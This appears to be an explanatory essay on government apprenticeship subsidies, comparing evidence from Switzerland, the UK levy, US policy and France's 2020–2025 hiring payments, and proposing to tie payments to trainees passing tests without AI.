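A government can't tell which juniors a firm would have hired anyway, so a subsidy covers them too. If employers would hire 80 trainees without the subsidy and 100 with it, the government spends $2 million to get 20 extra trainees, or $100,000 each. Swiss evidence suggests that this waste could be considerable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Decision to Train Apprentices* (Mühlemann, Schweri and colleagues, 2007) found that the net cost of training affected whether a firm trained apprentices at all, but not how many it took on once it did. A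 subsidy would therefore do the most good at firms that have no trainees, and very little at firms with an established scheme.

Since 2017, UK employers with a pay bill above £3 million a year have paid a levy of 0.5% on the amount above that threshold. In England, they can spend the money on apprenticeship training. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the year to July 2017 to about 376,000 the following year. The government tightened its training requirements in the same period, so the levy may not explain the whole fall. Many employers spent the money on existing staff, including managers, rather than on beginners.

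Recent British policy changes aim to shift apprenticeship funding towards young people. From January 2026 the government stopped funding new master's-level apprenticeships in England for most people aged 22 or over. In the November 2025 Budget it also promised to pay the full cost of apprenticeship training for under-25s at small and medium-sized firms. The first change may make it harder to develop future senior staff, because accounting firms had used master's-level apprenticeships to train graduates for professional work, and many graduates are already 22 when they start.

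**The United States** relies more on targets and grants. In April 2025 President Trump ordered government departments to plan for more than one million new active apprentices a year. The order mainly concerned skilled trades, where AI has had less effect on junior hiring than in offices. Since July 2026, federal Pell grants, which help poorer students pay for college, have also been available for job-training courses as short as eight weeks, though that is too little time to acquire much judgement.

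**France** tried a policy closer to what a shortage of future managers would call for. From July 2020 it paid employers up to €8,000 for the first year of each apprenticeship, including those for students on degree courses up to master's level. New contracts rose from about 320,000 in 2018 to more than 800,000 in 2022, with most of the growth in higher education. *Apprentissage : un bilan des années folles*, by the economist Bruno Coquet (2023), argues that the payments were far more generous than necessary and that much of the money went to employers of students who would easily have found work without it. In February 2025 the government cut the payment to €5,000 at firms with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 at larger ones.

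The French experience suggests that governments can get employers to take on many more young people in office jobs, but at a high price. Coquet's objection may weaken if AI makes it harder for graduates to find work, because fewer of the subsidised recruits would have found a job anyway. But these schemes pay per trainee, so an employer can collect the money even if its apprentices forward AI's answers without reading them. A government that wanted future leaders would have to tie at least part of the payment to what trainees can do at the end of their training, for instance by releasing the last instalment only when an apprentice passes an independent test without AI.
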